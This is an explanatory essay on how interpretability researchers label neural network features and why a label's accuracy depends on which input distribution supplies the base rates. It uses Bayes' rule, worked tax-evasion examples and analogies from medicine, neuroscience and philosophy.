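# Choosing the Input Distribution for Judging What a Neural Network Component Responds To

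## What it means to say that a network component responds to something

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by examining their internal parts. Much of its output consists of short descriptions of what a part of a language model responds to, such as dates or errors in computer code. To write one, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and describe what the passages that most activate the part have in common. When the part becomes active on a new text, they often infer that a date or coding error is present, and say that the part "detects" such things. How well an activation supports that inference depends on how common those things are and how often the part is active, and neither frequency is defined until researchers choose which texts to count.

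### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the vector for a pronoun can gain information about the name it refers to. A multilayer perceptron then processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and, in the simplest design, outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

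A researcher with access to the model can read a number for each neuron at each token, called the neuron's activation. The neuron fires when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, often zero.

Most neurons do not have a single meaning, which makes them inconvenient units of explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Attention heads are no easier to interpret, according to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Each combination is a direction in the space of activation vectors, and researchers call a direction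 a feature when they treat it as one unit. The word "component" covers neurons, attention heads and features.

Nothing in the architecture marks where the features are, so researchers have to extract them, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

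Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation on this input (zero for almost all features), and $b$ is a constant vector. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total feature activity, and the second penalty keeps the number of active features small. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. One feature in the largest SAE activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it.

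Two datasets shape an SAE feature before anyone looks at what it fires on: the text used to train the model, and the text run through the model to collect activations for training the SAE. Bricken and colleagues list them separately, with 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, for the model and 8 billion activation samples for the SAE. Templeton and colleagues found that chemical elements common in the training text almost always had their own feature, while rare ones did not. They could not say which dataset was responsible, since the SAE's data closely resembled the model's. Kissane and colleagues, whose result Sharkey and colleagues report, looked specifically at the SAE's data. They found that SAEs trained on pretraining text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did.

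### How a component gets its label

A label is a short description in words of what a component responds to. People used to write labels by hand, which is impractical for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, automated this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, after reading excerpts on which the neuron was highly active. It then used only the label to predict the neuron's activation at each token of further excerpts, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. More than 1,000 neurons got a label that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said at the time that most labels scored poorly, and that even a high-scoring label might fail badly on text unlike the excerpts it was based on.

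Later pipelines keep the same steps. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded the activations of SAE features over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a corpus that resembles the pretraining data of Meta's first Llama model. For each feature, they showed a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and asked it to describe the feature. One feature was active on phrases such as "return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the model described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often of return or reversal. A second language model then received the description and a mix of passages, and predicted which ones activate the feature.

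The choice of labelling corpus affects which features appear dead. In one SAE with 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired on 10 million tokens of the labelling corpus, RedPajama-v2. When the team switched to a version of the Pile, which is closer to that SAE's training data, the figure dropped to 1%. A feature that seems dead may respond to a kind of text that the corpus lacks. Templeton and colleagues counted about 65% of their largest SAE's features as dead based on a 10-million-token sample, and that count also depends on the sample.

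It also matters which passages the describer sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed only the strongest activations, they got concise, specific labels that fitted those passages and missed much of what the feature did at lower strength. Sampling across the whole range of activation had the opposite fault, and some labels came out too broad to mean much. On the other hand, the same team found that it made little difference to the scores whether the labelling text was the SAE's own training data. That is some comfort, though the corpora they describe are both broad collections of pretraining text, and the comparison says little about text of another kind. (With narrower datasets and an older model, BERT, human annotators gave the same directions dramatically different meanings.)

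The label that best fits a feature can change when it is tested on a wider range of inputs. Templeton and colleagues examined by hand a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in a Python function. Someone who had seen only that input would have labeled the feature "typos". However, it did not fire on typos in ordinary English prose, and it did fire on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, which involves no misspelling. The team settled on errors in code as the label, but noted that they had not shown that the feature covers every kind of code error.

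Scoring a label also requires choosing inputs, and this choice is the easiest to overlook because the result is a single number, reported without the corpus it came from. Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 passages where the feature fires and 100 where it does not, although they estimate that a feature fires on fewer than one passage in ten thousand in the corpus itself. Bills and colleagues used five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains how a wrong label can pass this test. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", and five random excerpts will almost never contain "2001", so the label can get a perfect score even though one of the two years it names is wrong.

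Some current tests are stricter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles for writing labels and for testing them, and adds harder negatives, which are passages where the feature is silent while a similar feature fires. But scores still depend on how the test is built, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that pipeline settings affect them more than the design of the SAE does. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored tests on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, in which a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. Passages where the feature was silent had a fixed number of marks, usually more than the other passages had. A rule that was given this number and counted the marks, without using the label, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy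 on firing and on silent passages) of 0.969, while the language models that read the label reached 0.838. Chen found that the level of a score is weak evidence about the label, but did not find that published rankings of features were wrong.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to write a label directly from a feature's direction, without collecting any passages on which the feature fires. This method needs no corpus for labelling, but testing whether the label is true still requires inputs.

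### Two claims in one label

Calling a feature "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" implies both that it fires when a text mentions the bridge and that a text mentions the bridge when it fires. The probability of the first, P(fires | concept), is the feature's sensitivity. The probability of the second, P(concept | fires), is its positive predictive value, or PPV. One can be high while the other is low. A feature that fires on everything about San Francisco catches every mention of the bridge, but most of its activations have nothing to do with the bridge. A feature that fires only on the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge at sunset" has perfect PPV but misses nearly every mention. Calculating one probability from the other with Bayes' rule requires the base rates, which are how often texts mention the bridge and how often the feature fires.

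Researchers have mostly measured the PPV, which is easier to measure than sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations of each of four features from the SAE's training data and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the label. They call this property specificity, though statisticians use that word for something else. The text almost always matched the label when the activation was strong, and less often when it was weak. Measuring sensitivity requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept, which they didn't know how to produce, so they did only a basic check. They found that the bridge feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

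Huang and colleagues tested both claims together, reading a label as the statement that a neuron fires on all and only the texts that fit it. They sampled 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had originally scored at least 0.8. To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing the concept. To measure positive predictive value (PPV), they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired. Average sensitivity was 0.64 and average PPV was 0.50. (Their paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usual terms if firing is treated as a test for the concept.) A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Even these high-scoring labels often failed in both directions, though the exact figures depend on the mixture of written and collected sentences.

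Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) described an argument common in the brain-imaging literature and called it reverse inference. A researcher finds that a task activates brain area Z, notes that other studies found Z active when people engaged in mental process X, and concludes that the task engages X. In an example from the primer *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention, and therefore an active amygdala does not show that a person is afraid. The argument would be deductively valid only if Z were active when X occurs and at no other time. Poldrack thought researchers could still use it, because an activation is evidence for X. The strength of that evidence depends on the area's selectivity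 (how far it responds to X rather than to other things) and on how likely X was to begin with. Concluding from a feature's activation that its concept is present is also a reverse inference.

### Four populations of inputs

How likely a concept is "to begin with" depends on the reference distribution, which is the population of inputs, with their frequencies, over which one computes the rates. This distribution fixes two base rates, the prevalence of the concept (the share of inputs that contain it) and the component's firing rate (the share of inputs on which it fires). The first principle in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is to ask how much an interpretation depends on the way someone measured it. For claims about what a component responds to, the reference distribution is a large part of the measurement. Four kinds of input are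 candidates for this distribution.

Pretraining data consists of the web pages, books and code from which the model first learned to predict text. Researchers can often sample it, or a public corpus much like it, and most existing component labels are based on such samples.

Deployment traffic is the messages people and programs send to a finished model and what the model writes back. Anyone who uses a feature as an alarm in a working product will run it on this traffic, but few people outside the company operating the model can see those messages.

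A curated test set consists of inputs that researchers chose or wrote to contain, or to lack, a given concept. The researchers therefore know whether each input contains the concept, and their choices also determine how common it is in the set.

Searched inputs are inputs that a person or an algorithm found or constructed because a component fires, or fails to fire, on them contrary to its label. A single such input can refute the claim that the component fires on all and only the texts its label describes, but the search doesn't show how often such inputs would occur naturally.

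The same feature can have a different prevalence, firing rate and positive predictive value on each of the four input distributions. Which distribution should set the base rates when someone says that the feature detects something?

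## How the base rate changes what an activation tells you

An invented feature labeled "tax evasion" fires on 90% of the passages that mention tax evasion, so its sensitivity $s$ is 0.9. It also fires on one in a thousand of the other passages, so its false-positive rate $f$ is 0.001. These numbers are optimistic, since the sensitivity is well above the average that Huang, Geiger and colleagues found for neurons in GPT-2 XL.

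Suppose that one in 10,000 passages of broad web text mentions tax evasion, and that we run a million passages through the model. A hundred mention tax evasion, and the feature fires on 90 of them. The other 999,900 do not, and the feature fires on about 1,000 of them. So only 90 of the roughly 1,090 firings, or about 8%, are on passages that mention tax evasion. Someone who concludes from a firing that the passage mentions tax evasion will be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

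### Bayes' rule for a feature

Let $p$ be the prevalence of the concept. A share $sp$ of all inputs contain the concept and make the feature fire, and a share $f(1-p)$ lack the concept and make it fire anyway. Together they give the firing rate:

$$P(\text{fires}) = sp + f(1-p)$$

The PPV is the first share divided by the total, which is Bayes' rule:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

On web text this comes to 0.00009 / 0.00109, the 8% from before. Without any change to the model, the PPV rises to 90% in a personal finance assistant if one message in a hundred there mentions tax evasion (a real operator would have to measure this rate), and to 99.9% on a balanced test set, where half the passages mention it.

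The rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{s}{f} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The likelihood ratio, $s/f$, is 900 here, so the feature is 900 times as likely to fire on a passage with the concept as on a passage without it. A firing therefore multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 900, whatever they were before. The odds rise from 1:9,999 to about 1:11 on web text, from 1:99 to about 9:1 on the finance assistant, and from 1:1 to 900:1 on the test set. A firing makes the concept more likely than not only where the prevalence is above 1 in 901.

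*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the standard example of breast cancer screening, with a sensitivity of 80%, a false-positive rate of 10% and a prevalence of 1%. Only about 7% of women who test positive once have cancer, yet even physicians often give the sensitivity when asked for the PPV.

The two base rates also give an upper bound on the PPV that doesn't require knowing $s$ or $f$. Correct firings cannot outnumber the inputs that contain the concept, so the PPV is at most the prevalence divided by the firing rate. If a feature fires ten times as often as its concept occurs, at least nine in ten of its firings are false.

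If a researcher searches for inputs that activate the feature but don't mention tax evasion, the prevalence and the PPV on those inputs are both zero by construction.

It is rare to be able to check the formula from end to end, because people usually have no independent record of which detections were right. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case in finance. Their detector looks for economic announcements in the prices of stock-index futures, and accepts a time window if the price moves sharply within two minutes. Official calendars show which windows really contained an announcement. They ran the detector on three lists of candidate dates:

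| Candidate dates | Prevalence | Share of detections that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting dates | 100% | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5% for the third list, whereas Bayes' rule gave 17.7%. The Bayes calculation used each list's own sensitivity, estimated from the counts as 0.90 for the first list and just under 0.7 for the other two, so it assumed only that the false-positive rate carried over between lists.

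Huang, Wan and Ou also explain why a test at high prevalence reveals little about false positives. When nearly every input contains the concept, the PPV is close to 1 whatever the false-positive rate. The balanced set has a milder version of this problem. If the tax feature had ten times as many false positives, its PPV on that set would drop from 99.9% to 98.9%, which few people would notice. On web text it would drop from 8% to less than 1%.

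### When the kinds of input change too

Recomputing the PPV for a new prevalence assumes that $s$ and $f$ stay the same. They do if only the share of passages about tax evasion changes, and the kinds of passages within each group, those about tax evasion and those not, stay the same. For medical tests, *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* states this assumption as the condition that disease status is the only variable affecting the result. I don't expect text to meet this condition often, because a setting where a concept is more common usually also has more of everything related to that concept.

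Suppose that the tax feature's false positives all come from near misses, which are passages about taxes that do not mention evasion, and that it fires on a tenth of these. If near misses make up 1% of the web passages without the concept, the false-positive rate is 0.001, as before. Taxes come up more often in messages to a finance assistant, so suppose near misses make up 10% of the messages without the concept. The false-positive rate is then 0.01, and the PPV is about 48% instead of 90%, even though the feature responds to each kind of passage exactly as it did on web text.

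Sensitivity can change in the same way. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". In a dataset where "Tom" always follows "Hello", the label "Tom" looks perfect, with a sensitivity of 1. In ordinary prose, the feature misses nearly all occurrences of "Tom" because most follow some other word. In the same paper's comparison of labels with ground-truth regular expressions, about half the labels were essentially perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

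Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace much of it to borderline cases, which a test is most likely to get wrong. For example, a pregnancy test would seem more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, which includes more women in the first weeks of pregnancy. In another, hypothetical example, a doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection. One study compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with orthopaedic patients, and found a sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) of 97% each. Another, in the general population, found 72% and 92%. At a prevalence of 10%, the first pair implies a PPV of 78% and the second 50%.

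Sensitivity needs a reference distribution as much as the PPV does. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that the usual definition, "the proportion of individuals with the disease who test positive", doesn't specify which population those individuals belong to.

When only the prevalence changes, a researcher can correct for it by calculation. A change in the kinds of input calls for new measurements, but a researcher who has measured the false-positive rate separately on near misses and on everything else can reuse those two rates by reweighting them for the new mixture, as in the tax example, as long as the feature behaves the same way within each kind.

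### Scores that move with prevalence

Researchers seldom report $s$, $f$ and $p$ separately. They more often give a single score, and some of these scores depend on prevalence while others do not. F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. Correlation here is between two yes-or-no variables, whether the feature fires and whether the concept is present. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the two agree. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random input with the concept has a higher activation than a random input without it, with ties counting half. For the tax feature, treated as simply on or off, the scores are:

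| Inputs | Prevalence | PPV | F1 | Correlation | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.999 | 0.9495 |
| Finance assistant, $f$ = 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.9495 |
| Finance assistant, $f$ = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.989 | 0.9450 |
| Balanced test set, $f$ = 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.9495 |

Accuracy is highest on web text, even though eleven in twelve firings there are false. A feature that never fired would be even more accurate, at 0.9999. Zhang and Wang (2026) describe the same problem in tests of labels in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. Suppose a feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens, but its label names only Socrates. A random sample will probably contain neither, so a judge who always predicts "does not fire" gets a perfect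 score whatever the label is.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show the same pattern with 20 items. Going from ten positives to five, while sensitivity and specificity both stay at 0.6, lowers the PPV from 0.60 to 0.33, F1 from 0.60 to 0.43 and the correlation from 0.20 to 0.17. (Accuracy does not move in their example, but only because sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal.)

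AUC doesn't depend on prevalence because it always compares one input that has the concept with one that lacks it, however many there are of each. For the same reason, AUC can be high even when PPV is low. AUC is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Thresholds with a false-positive rate below 0.01 fall in the leftmost hundredth of the plot, so they can add at most 0.01 to the area. But if a concept occurs once in 10,000 inputs, only those thresholds can be useful, because at a false-positive rate of 0.01, even a feature that detects every instance of the concept has a PPV of about 1%.

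*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), which concerns classifiers trained on a model's activations, suggests that sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 1% can matter more than AUC when monitoring is costly. This is a stricter measure, but a 1% false-positive rate is still far too high for a concept as rare as tax evasion in web text. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring of language models, uses a score called Precision@π, which applies Bayes' rule to the measured sensitivity and specificity and an assumed deployment prevalence π. This score accounts for prevalence directly, but its accuracy depends on whether the measured sensitivity and specificity carry over to deployment.

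### Whether a score notices a bad label

A score for labels should drop when the label gets worse. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores against this requirement. Their first example is a neuron tested on six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires on the first three, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | PPV | Sensitivity | Intersection over union |
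|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" has a perfect PPV even though it is too general, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect sensitivity even though they are too narrow. Only "pet" gets a perfect score on intersection over union, which is the number of pictures where the neuron fires and the label fits, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

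The paper uses the same reversed names as Huang, Geiger and colleagues. It calls P(concept | fires) "recall" and P(fires | concept) "precision" because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Its "AUC" is also reversed, and it calls the usual AUC "Inverse AUC".

The paper then turns the example into two sanity checks. The Missing Labels Test removes half of a concept's positive labels at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds positive labels to random inputs until the concept has twice as many positive labels, which imitates a label that is too general. A score passes if it reliably drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the checks on real units in vision and language models and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. The five scores that passed were F1, intersection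 over union, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity. PPV, sensitivity, accuracy and AUC failed when used alone.

Most of the failures come from rarity. For an idealised neuron that fires on one input in a thousand, removing half the labels halves the PPV but lowers the usual AUC by only 0.0003. All five scores that passed depend on prevalence. A score can reflect that false firings outnumber correct ones only if it takes into account how many inputs of each sort there are, so it has to change when those numbers do. An F1 of 0.9 therefore means little without the input distribution. Reporting $s$ and $f$ together avoids this problem, since anyone can then calculate the PPV for a given prevalence. Values of $f$ have to be compared by their ratio, though, because the difference between 0.001 and 0.01 looks negligible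 but means ten times as many false alarms.

Passing the checks is a minimum requirement. In a second comparison, on units whose function was already known, correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones. Most of these units were in a network's final layer, so they may not be typical. Cosine similarity also did well, but it did much worse when the team added a constant to every activation, which doesn't change what a neuron responds to.

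Even a good scoring method can fail if the sample is poorly drawn. When Oikarinen and colleagues imitated OpenAI's mixture of top activations and random excerpts, using 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of real units, compared with almost 100% on the full data. As in the example of the years 2000 and 2001, a small random sample seldom contains the inputs that would count against the label. Suppose someone labels the tax evasion feature "taxes", and 1% of web passages are about taxes. A random sample of 25 will contain no such passage 78% of the time, and then the label isn't penalized for being too general. Oikarinen and colleagues give this as the reason OpenAI's high-scoring labels did so much worse when Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested them.

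Oversampling strong activations is harmless if the calculation corrects for it. In a follow-up on vision models, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues favoured the inputs likely to be most informative, then weighted each one by its natural frequency divided by its sampling frequency. They needed about 30 times fewer human ratings than with uniform sampling. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters most when a concept is rare. If one image in a thousand contains the concept, one rating per image yields about 130 false positives and at most one true positive per thousand images.

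### Subtracting what chance would give

A feature that fires at random has a PPV equal to the prevalence, which on a balanced test set is 50%. Zhang and Wang remove this free credit with a prevalence-corrected containment score. With $r$ for the PPV, it is

$$\frac{r-p}{1-p}$$

The score is 0 when the feature fires independently of the concept and 1 when the feature fires only when the concept is present. A PPV of 60% gives (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2 on the balanced set, but (0.6 − 0.01) / 0.99, or about 0.6, on the finance assistant. Zhang and Wang applied the score to 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data, where they knew the true concepts. They picked the best-fitting concept for each feature on 25,000 examples and scored the match on another 25,000. The average scores were around 0.1.

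Corrected scores from different distributions are still not comparable. The tax feature scores 0.08 on web text, 0.90 on the finance assistant (with $f$ = 0.001) and 0.998 on the balanced set. The score also doesn't measure sensitivity, so a feature that fires only on one narrow type of tax evasion gets a perfect 1.

### The threshold for firing

All these rates depend on how strong an activation has to be to count as firing. Raising this threshold can lower the sensitivity and the false-positive rate but never raise them. The PPV rises if the false-positive rate falls by a larger factor than the sensitivity does. This usually happens, and it fits Templeton and colleagues' finding that strong activations in Claude 3 Sonnet matched the label more often than weak ones. It is not guaranteed, because a feature's strongest activations may be on something the label leaves out.

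The best threshold also depends on the prevalence. Suppose a higher threshold lowers the tax feature's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.6 and its false-positive rate from 0.001 to 0.00005. On web text, the PPV rises from 8% to 55%, which may well be worth missing another 30% of the mentions. On the finance assistant, with the original near misses, the PPV rises only from 90% to 99%, so the same loss of sensitivity is harder to justify.

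A threshold's numerical value is a poor guide to how strict it is. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* counted a feature as active if its maximum activation exceeded 0.1 in one model and 100 in another, because the two models' activations are on different scales. In a simulation by Huang, Wan and Ou, one detector required a price move of ten standard deviations and another a move of three. The first used the standard deviation over one second and had a false-positive rate of 0.361, while the second used the standard deviation over two minutes and had a rate of 0.0027. At a prevalence of 2%, the positive predictive value was 5% for the first and 88% for the second.

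Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by counting a fixed fraction of inputs, those with the highest activations, as firing. This sets the firing rate in advance, which limits how high the PPV can be. If the top 5% of inputs count as firing and the concept occurs once in 10,000 inputs, at most 0.2% of the firings can be correct. The activation value that marks the top 5% also differs between web text and a finance assistant's messages, so a comparison between the two has to use the same activation threshold for both and let the percentage vary.

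## Deciding which inputs a claim about a component is about

The tax evasion feature is correct in 8% of its firings on web text and 90% on a finance assistant's messages. Its PPV depends on the inputs, so more measurement will not reveal a single true value. Whether the feature "detects tax evasion" depends on which inputs the speaker meant, so the first step is to write down the claim, including the population it covers, before choosing any data. Someone who measures first and words the claim afterwards can usually find inputs on which the label looks good.

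Hu and colleagues similarly advise researchers who offer mechanistic explanations in general to be precise enough about what they want to explain to determine what an explanation has to capture. Otherwise readers may take away a wider claim than the evidence covers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several such gaps between claims and evidence. In one, an experiment shows an effect on certain prompts, and the implied claim is that the mechanism generalises beyond them.

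### Four claims and the inputs that test them

A person who says that a feature detects tax evasion may mean any of the following.

| Claim | Inputs to test it on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training shaped the feature to respond to tax evasion | Pretraining data, and the data of later training stages | Firing on tax evasion never improved the model's output in training |
| When the feature fires in this product, the message probably mentions tax evasion | Deployment traffic | Most firings are on other messages |
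| The feature can tell tax evasion from legal tax avoidance | A curated test set containing both | The feature fires about equally often on both |
| The feature never fires without tax evasion | Searched inputs | One firing on an input about something else |

The claim about telling evasion from avoidance doesn't depend on how common each one is. A researcher can therefore make the test set half evasion and half avoidance without distorting the result, provided the two halves don't differ in some other way. Mouraux and Iannetti (2018), in *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, make this point about pain. A painful stimulus is also unpleasant, attention-grabbing and relevant to what a person does next, so the painless stimulus has to match it in all these respects, as the sound of fingernails on a blackboard might. Otherwise, a difference in brain activity may have nothing to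 do with pain.

The claim that a feature never fires without its concept covers every input, so a single exception refutes it and no number of successes proves it. Mouraux and Iannetti use "specific" for this all-or-nothing property and "selective" for the graded one. They consider specificity practically impossible to demonstrate, because a researcher would have to test every condition that might produce a response. Refuting it can be much easier. Painful stimuli activate a group of brain areas that many researchers called the "pain matrix", but patients born unable to feel pain show a virtually identical response, so the response is not specific to pain.

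### One firing, several reference classes

Naming the product doesn't always determine which population of inputs to use. Suppose the tax feature fires on a message in which a user of the finance assistant has pasted a newspaper article. We know that 90% of the feature's firings in the assistant are correct, but suppose that only 30% of its firings on newspaper articles are. The message belongs to both groups, so it is unclear how likely it is to mention tax evasion.

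Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, trace it to John Venn in 1866 and later to Hans Reichenbach. By their definition, it arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the frequency of interest differs between them. In an example they take from the philosopher Renée Bolinger, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only ten pay. Ten of the attendees are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 10% if we class him with the scouts and 33% if we class him with the Canadians. (With these exact numbers, Alfred must have paid if he is the only Canadian scout, since nine scouts and two Canadians paid but only ten people did. The puzzle returns if an eleventh person paid.)

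Reichenbach advised resolving such conflicts by gathering statistics on the overlap between the classes. Here the overlap is newspaper articles that users pasted into the assistant, so an operator would measure how often the component fires on those. This is often possible, but the operator can't keep narrowing the class indefinitely, because each added detail leaves fewer cases to count.

Alan Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is which of the numbers is *the* probability. Hájek dissolves it by treating every probability as conditional on something. On this view, "P(concept | fires)" is incomplete, and P(concept | fires, web text) and P(concept | fires, assistant) are different quantities, so they can have different values. The epistemological problem remains, because the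 operator still has to decide which of them to rely on for a given message.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose two monitoring systems give each firing a probability of being correct, and they disagree about a large share of the firings. Those firings form a reference class. Counting how many of them are correct will show that at least one system is wrong there, and how to improve it. Two systems that fit the evidence equally well therefore can't keep disagreeing about a large share of cases. However, this argument applies only once a distribution has been fixed. It can help an operator decide how to subdivide the assistant's traffic, but not whether to use that traffic or pretraining text.

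### What training selected the component to do

Some theories of function would, if correct, give one input distribution priority over others. Calling a component a "tax evasion feature" suggests not only that it often responds to tax evasion but that doing so is its function. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains the best-known account of function with the example of the heart, whose function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander built theories of mental content, known as teleosemantics, on this idea. The same idea can be applied to a network component.

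1. A label states what a component has the function of responding to, which is more than what its activity correlates with.
2. A part's function is whatever effect explains, through a history of selection, why the part is there. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise did not help anyone's ancestors survive.
3. Training is a history of selection.
4. This selection took place on the training data, with the frequencies found there.
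5. The training data are therefore the right reference distribution for a label.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the third premise, following the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière, who describe training as selection through learning. The fourth premise depends on how gradient descent, the standard training method, works. It repeatedly and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the model's average error on a batch of text. Because only the average matters, a response that raises error on some texts can survive if it lowers error more on others, once both effects are weighted by how common the texts are.

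In a million web passages, the tax feature fires correctly 90 times and falsely about 1,000 times. Suppose that each correct firing reduces the model's prediction error by 0.5 units and each false one increases it by 0.01. The correct firings then reduce error by 45 units in total, and the false ones increase it by about 10, so training would tend to keep the feature even though 92% of its firings are false. A low PPV on the training data is therefore compatible with the claim that training shaped the feature to respond to tax evasion. To test that claim, a researcher has to find out whether the firings reduced the model's prediction error.

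The most famous objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being assembled by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Swampman's brain has the same causal organisation as ours, but according to teleosemantics its states would represent nothing because it has no history of selection. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which this case was the main reason the author's colleagues did not adopt the theory. A network version would be a random number generator that happened to print the exact weights of a trained model. The tax feature in that network would have no function, yet every rate measured on any inputs would match the trained model's. A historian of the model might accept that the feature has no function, but an operator choosing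 an alarm could reasonably reply that the feature's history is irrelevant to that choice.

A second difficulty is that a history of selection may not determine a single function. This is the main difficulty according to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its natural surroundings are often flies. Neander takes the frog's visual state to represent something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system evolved to respond to such things. Millikan takes it to represent food, because snapping only benefits the frog if there is food. The tax feature raises the same question if nearly all training passages about tax evasion also mention hidden income. Firing on hidden income would have helped on the same passages as firing on tax evasion, so the training data would not distinguish between them.

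Pretraining may also be a poor basis for attributing functions that involve the world outside the text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that predicting missing words is a task about the relations between words. A feature could help with that task by tracking the vocabulary that surrounds tax evasion, whether or not anyone in the text evades tax. Coelho Mollo and Millière find a better basis in later training that rewards a model for matching its output to the facts.

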